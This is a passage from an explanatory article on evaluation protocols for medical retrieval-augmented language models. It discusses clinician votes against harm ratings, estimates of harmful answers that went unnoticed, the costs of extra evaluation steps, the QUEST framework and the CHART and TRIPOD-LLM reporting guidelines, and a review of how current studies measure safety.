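| Harmful answers among those preferred | 1.5% (9 of 616) | 0.8% to 2.8% |

Clinicians preferred the baseline, but retrieval halved the rate of harmful answers. It removed 24 harmful answers and introduced 8 (binomial test, $p=0.007$). If the study had collected only votes, the baseline would have looked better despite being more dangerous. With both results, the developers could keep retrieval and try to make its answers clearer.

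In the 32 pairs with one harmful answer, clinicians chose the safe answer 22 times and the harmful one 7 times. Their votes therefore reflected safety to some extent, but the 760 pairs without harm outweighed these 32.

The study can also estimate how many harmful answers both the clinicians and the checker missed. Suppose the clinicians identified 32 harmful answers and the checker identified 36, with 20 on both lists, so they found 48 between them. The clinicians found 20 of the checker's 36, or 56%. If they found the same share of all harmful answers, the true total would be about $32/0.56\approx57$, and about nine went unnoticed. The real number is probably higher, because both are likely to catch obvious errors and miss subtle ones.

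Elhassan and colleagues recommend publishing failure rates by specialty as well. On their platform, clinicians rated 38% of pathology answers as harmful or inaccurate, but only 0.5% of endocrinology answers. The pathology questions may have been harder, but an overall average would hide the difference.

### What the extra steps cost

Filling in the harm forms first may change which answer clinicians choose. A clinician who has just written down that a dose is dangerous will probably give that danger more weight than one who only had to pick the better answer. The votes would then overstate how well ordinary preferences reflect safety. To measure this effect, the researchers could randomly assign a fifth of the clinicians to vote first and rate harm afterwards.

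*Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, a study of questions about bone stress injuries, hid citations, which removes part of what retrieval offers. Revealing citations after the first vote restores it, but clinicians may be reluctant to change their choice. Showing citations to a separate group from the start avoids that reluctance but requires more clinicians.

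Longer forms also tire people, and a tired judge may tick "no harm" to finish sooner. If each pair takes five minutes, compared with about two in the study by Feng and colleagues, 800 pairs would take about 67 hours, or 40 minutes for each of 100 clinicians. Recruiting that many could be difficult, because at that survey's 1.2% completion rate, the researchers would have to email more than 8,000 physicians.

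The independent check probably takes the most time. At ten minutes per answer, 1,600 answers take about 267 hours. To save time, reviewers could check every answer that a clinician marked as harmful and a random quarter of the rest, then multiply the harms found in that quarter by four. The estimate would be less precise, because each harm found in the sample counts as four.

### QUEST and the reporting guidelines

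Tam and colleagues based their proposed framework, QUEST, on a review of 142 studies in which people evaluated medical answers from language models. It has 17 dimensions in five groups: quality of information, understanding and reasoning, expression style, safety and harm, and trust and confidence. The protocol follows QUEST's advice on training, blinding and settling disagreements. Tam and colleagues also suggest an established scale for rating the severity of harm, which researchers could use instead of inventing their own.

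Tam and colleagues recommend at least 130 samples and six evaluators for clinical uses, but 130 samples are too few to measure rare harm. A system that gives harmful answers 2% of the time would produce only two or three in 130, and finding none would still be compatible with a true rate of 2.3%. The 130 comes from the 75th percentile of sample sizes in earlier studies, not from a power calculation. The recommendation is still a big improvement on common practice, since the median study of clinical decision support had two evaluators and 22 samples.

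QUEST also recommends repeating the evaluation until the evaluators reach a kappa of about 0.7. This is hard when harm is rare. Suppose two clinicians each mark 30 of 1,000 answers as harmful and have 15 in common. They agree on 97% of answers, but kappa is only 0.48, because two people who rarely mark anything would agree on 94% by chance. The 0.7 target is better suited to practice questions with more harmful answers. Repeating the real ratings until everyone agrees could hide doubt about what is dangerous.

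Researchers can also follow QUEST without measuring harm directly. *Accuracy and Knowledge Base Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash, and DeepSeek-V3*, a study of questions about weight-loss surgery, describes itself as closely aligned with the framework but acknowledges that it considered safety only indirectly, through correctness.

Two guidelines cover what researchers should publish. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, present CHART, a checklist with 39 subitems. Under CHART, researchers should report whether evaluators were blinded, how they chose the sample size, and how they assessed potentially harmful answers. A retrieval system counts as a "tuned model", so researchers should also describe the data they added. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language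 models*, ask researchers to report the assessors' qualifications, instructions and level of agreement. Their checklist covers the types of error in answers but has no separate item for harm.

Neither guideline sets a standard for the study itself. If a paper reported that two unblinded doctors judged 20 answers and found no harm, it could meet the CHART items even though readers would know the evidence was weak.

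### How current practice compares

Most studies of medical retrieval systems do much less than the protocol requires. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 such studies.

| What the study reported | Number of studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human evaluation | 94 of 157 | 60% |
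| Agreement between raters, where people evaluated answers | 26 of 94 | 28% |
| Separate evaluation of the search | 47 of 157 | 30% |
| Formal evaluation of safety | 45 of 157 | 29% |
| Whether citations were correct | 12 of 157 | 8% |

Some researchers may have done these checks without describing them. Even the 45 safety evaluations measured different things. About half used ratings of safety, harm or clinical risk, while others counted invented statements or tested whether a system blocked harmful content. Zhao and colleagues point out that an answer can match its sources and still be unsafe if it omits a warning or ignores something specific to the patient. The checker in the protocol therefore needs both the cited documents and a list of what a safe answer must contain.

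Zhao and colleagues also suggest what to evaluate at each stage of testing, though they present these suggestions as considerations, not a validated checklist. For simulated cases, they include expert review, checks of individual claims or citations, and at least one measure of safety. The protocol covers all of these, but like 140 of the 157 studies, it tests answers outside clinical work. For a pilot with real users, Zhao and colleagues would add the time the tool takes, whether users trust it too much, and a plan for overseeing safety.
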